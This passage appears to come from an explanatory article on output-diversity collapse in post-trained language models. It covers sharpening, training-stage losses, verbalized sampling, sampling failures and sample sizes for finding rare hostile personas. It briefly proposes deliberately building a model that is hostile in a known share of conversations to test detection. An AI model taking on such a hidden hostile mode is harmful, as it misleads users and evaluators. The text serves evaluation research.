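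Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution over each token rather than over whole answers, so the result can differ. If the first token settles which persona is speaking, a temperature of 0.5 squares the 60% and the 40%, and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives A about 69%. The reversal depends on training having sharpened the distribution over whole answers.

Sharpening can also deepen a dip between two peaks. Suppose moderately hostile answers are 80% as likely as answers at either peak, and every level of hostility has the same number of wordings. Sharpening with a power of 4 makes the moderate answers 41% as likely, because $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. A slight dip in the base model can therefore look like a clear separation in the chatbot. Sharpening doesn't split a single normal curve, which stays normal at the same power, with half the standard deviation. A scarcity of intermediate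 answers after post-training is therefore weak evidence that the base model had distinct modes.

### The stage at which models lose variety

Typicality bias in ratings can't explain a loss of variety that happens before developers use any ratings. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model family Olmo 3 through its training stages. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used text embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think and Instruct versions went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero versions had only reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

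| Version | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both full versions, Think and Instruct, had their largest single loss of variety while learning from example answers. Karouzos and colleagues link Instruct's smaller loss to its examples, which came from more sources than the two teacher models used for Think. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost variety, so Instruct's smaller loss partly reflects a recovery.

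Evidence from other models also suggests causes besides ratings. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* includes a version of Mistral 7B whose public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human ratings. It was still much worse than its base model at producing varied answers on request. Training on example answers can also make a model favor particular story elements. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, cite a study that traced one model's tendency to write about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

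Olmo 3's outputs narrowed in meaning but not in wording. On story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who only counted different phrasings would conclude that the model had become more creative. Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

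Think's answers on contested topics are the most relevant to personas. The answers' variety of meaning fell by 78%, yet on balance the 16 answers to a prompt still contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model held several points of view or was incoherent. A researcher could check whether the contradictions follow a pattern, where a conversation with one unusual opinion also contains the others that usually go with it.

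### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after its remedy, which is to change the prompt. Instead of asking for a joke, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each. The idea is that a collapsed model returns the most typical response to any request, and the most typical set of five jokes contains different jokes. The table shows how varied the responses were in meaning, averaged across the models tested, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

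| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list of answers with probabilities gives 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer. Most of the gain comes from asking for a list, and for jokes the probabilities add little. Human readers also saw little difference, rating the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method had no advantage over asking for all the answers. On simple questions, with up to 1,000 answers from GPT-4o, coverage was 94.1% with a plain request for all answers and 92.2% with one that also asked for probabilities.

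The probabilities carry some information. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 name the US states with a probability for each, and compared these with how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, was 0.14, compared with 0.54 when the model named one state at a time and 0.44 for a plain list, which gives every state equal weight. They describe this as a toy task, and it doesn't establish that a model could report how often each of its own personas appears.

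The method also shows that much of the earlier variety can still be recovered after collapse. In the open Tulu 3 models, the variety of single answers fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference training, while the new prompt kept it at about 15%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is run cannot solve the problem alone, but they tested suppressing the model's written reasoning, which is a different intervention from the new prompt.

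A list of five characters shows what a model can write when someone asks for variety, but not how often it would adopt each character in an ordinary conversation. The five answers are also not independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context.

### Models that vary too much

Not every model is too uniform. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model's variety with that of the people it should imitate. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

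$$C(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)^2.$$

Two equally likely answers give a collision probability of 0.5, and ten give 0.1. The ratio $R$ is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. If $R$ is 2, the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and if $R$ is below 1, its answers are more varied than people's.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models on three opinion surveys and a collection of programming problems. On the surveys, three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth model's was close to 1. On the programming problems, where they measured how similar two programs were instead of whether they matched exactly, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers, and both Gemma models were less varied. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the medians toward 1 from either side. After roughly 3,000 survey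 examples, every model's median was within 10% of 1 on every survey, although smaller amounts of data had made one model more uniform.

A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the model gives the same answers as the human group, or that it has as many personas. If 90% of people say yes to a question and 90% of a model's answers are no, both have a collision probability of 0.82. A model that switches between a persona that always says yes and another that always says no could have the same collision probability as a single persona that picks at random.

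### Models that cannot flip a coin

Someone could try to restore variety by telling a model what distribution to follow. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tests this with GPT-4o at temperature 1. One prompt asked for the answer 1 half the time and the answer 5 half the time, with nothing in between. All 200 replies were 1, which met the instruction to avoid 2, 3 and 4 but not the even split, so the output had one peak instead of two. When the prompt asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 78% of replies were 42. When the prompt ruled out 42, 52% were 37.

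The same model could describe these distributions well. The researchers measured error by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The error averaged 0.52 when they sampled answers one at a time and 0.03 when the model described the distribution in a single reply. This gap is partly expected, because the prompt had already stated the target distribution. The result on opinion surveys is more impressive, because the model had to supply the distribution itself. Its description was 0.22 away from the real responses, compared with 0.46 for the answers it gave while playing individual people.

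Changing the sampling settings can't fix this. For some targets, the leading answer's score was more than 14 points above the next. Turning a 14-point gap into a 70–30 split would require a temperature of $14/\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 17, but the service allows at most 2. The researchers also added the weight changes from instruction tuning to two base models a quarter at a time. The sampling error rose with the amount added, so collapse in these models was gradual. The base models weren't good samplers either, but their average errors were around 0.2, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for the tuned versions.

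Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found an even odder case in a small Qwen model. Told to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The best method without training removed only 19% of the model's overall sampling error. Arabi and colleagues then trained the model on groups of answers, rewarding each answer according to

$$A_i = 2\,\bigl(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\bigr),$$

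where $q(x_i)$ is the target probability of answer $x_i$ and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is its frequency among the other answers in the group. If the target is an even split and 60 of 65 flips are heads, each head scores −0.84 and each tail 0.88. After this training, the probability of heads on the lopsided coin fell to 4.1%, which is still eight times too high. A similar method might let researchers build a model that is hostile in a known share of conversations, and then check whether their tests can find it.

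These failures occur when a model is asked to choose at random, and its answers may still vary without such a request. But the failures make it risky to infer from a single peak in the samples that a model can produce only one kind of answer. They also show why a model's description of its own variety is a poor substitute for sampling, since the description may be of an even split even if the model then gives the same answer 200 times.

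A model's most common answer can also depend on the language of the prompt. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to simulate a fair coin 50 times in each of four languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered tails at least 96% of the time in English, Chinese and Spanish, but heads 90% of the time in French. Qwen 3.6 Plus answered heads 32% of the time in English and 74% in Chinese. GPT 5.1 was nearly fair in Chinese (54–46), but gave one side in at least 96% of trials in French and Spanish.

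Pooling such results across prompts is especially misleading. Suppose a model asked to flip a coin always says tails in English and says heads 90% of the time in French. With equal numbers of conversations in each language, 45% of flips are heads, so the coin looks almost fair. If each conversation has two flips in separate branches, both are heads in 40.5% of conversations, twice the rate expected if the pooled flips were independent. An analyst who ignored the language would find two kinds of conversation and might suspect two personas, even though each prompt has a single fixed rate of heads.

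Mode collapse can make the false groups created by pooling prompts look more distinct, because it shrinks the variation within each prompt and may leave the differences between prompts in place. In the earlier example, the average politeness scores for English and Korean were 20 points apart, and the standard deviation within each language was 8. If collapse reduced that standard deviation to 2, the averages would be ten standard deviations apart, with practically no scores in the middle. That gap would reflect only the difference between the languages, even though an empty gap is normally good evidence of separate groups.

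### Searching for a rare mode

Small samples miss rare behaviour even without further sharpening. If a behavioural mode appears in a share $p$ of independent conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is $1-(1-p)^n$. When the share is 1%, it takes 299 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the mode. A sample of 16, as in the Olmo study, would miss it 85% of the time, and a sample of 50 would miss it 61% of the time. One example is too few to tell a persona from an odd reply, and it takes about 915 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least five.

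Sharpening quickly increases the number of conversations needed. A persona with a 5% share in the base model has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 59 conversations. At a power of 2, if all personas have equally many wordings, its share falls to about 0.28%, and the researcher needs about 1,080 conversations for the same chance. Failing to find a persona in a few hundred replies from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its base model couldn't produce it.

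Raising the temperature makes rare answers easier to find. Suppose that at temperature 1, a token that leads to a hostile persona has a probability of 1%, and the only alternative has 99%. At temperature 2, the 1% rises to about 9%, and 32 conversations are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the persona at least once. The 9% applies only at temperature 2, so it can't be used to estimate how often users at temperature 1 would meet the persona.

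High temperatures also produce nonsense. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (*Sampling More, Getting Less*, 2026) examined 14 models and found that a few tokens usually have most of the probability, followed by a long tail that mixes sensible tokens with senseless ones. Raising the temperature moves much of the probability to the senseless tokens before the sensible alternatives become common. These errors accumulate over a reply: if each token has a 2% chance of being senseless, only about 13% of 100-token replies contain no senseless tokens. An incoherent reply may sound like an unhinged character, so researchers should check whether a persona found at high temperature stays coherent once the temperature returns to normal.

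Varying the prompt is another way to search. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing languages across samples extends the range of outputs a model can reach. Forbidding the usual answer can also help, but often it only brings up the next most common one. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from 20 models, in which names such as Elara and Elias recur. When the common names were banned, the stories concentrated on new ones, and the model invented more names that no real person seems to have. Likewise, if a researcher bans the usual friendly tone, the ban itself could create the character that appears.

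A safer approach is to use high temperatures and unusual prompts only to find candidate personas, then measure how often they appear under the original prompt and temperature. Suppose a search turns up a hostile reply that begins with three distinctive tokens. If these tokens have probabilities of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.5 in turn under the original settings, the opening has a probability of 1%. If the researcher then samples a hundred continuations of that opening and 90 are hostile, about 0.9% of replies to the original prompt are hostile and begin this way. The total share of hostile replies could be higher, since other openings may lead to the same persona.
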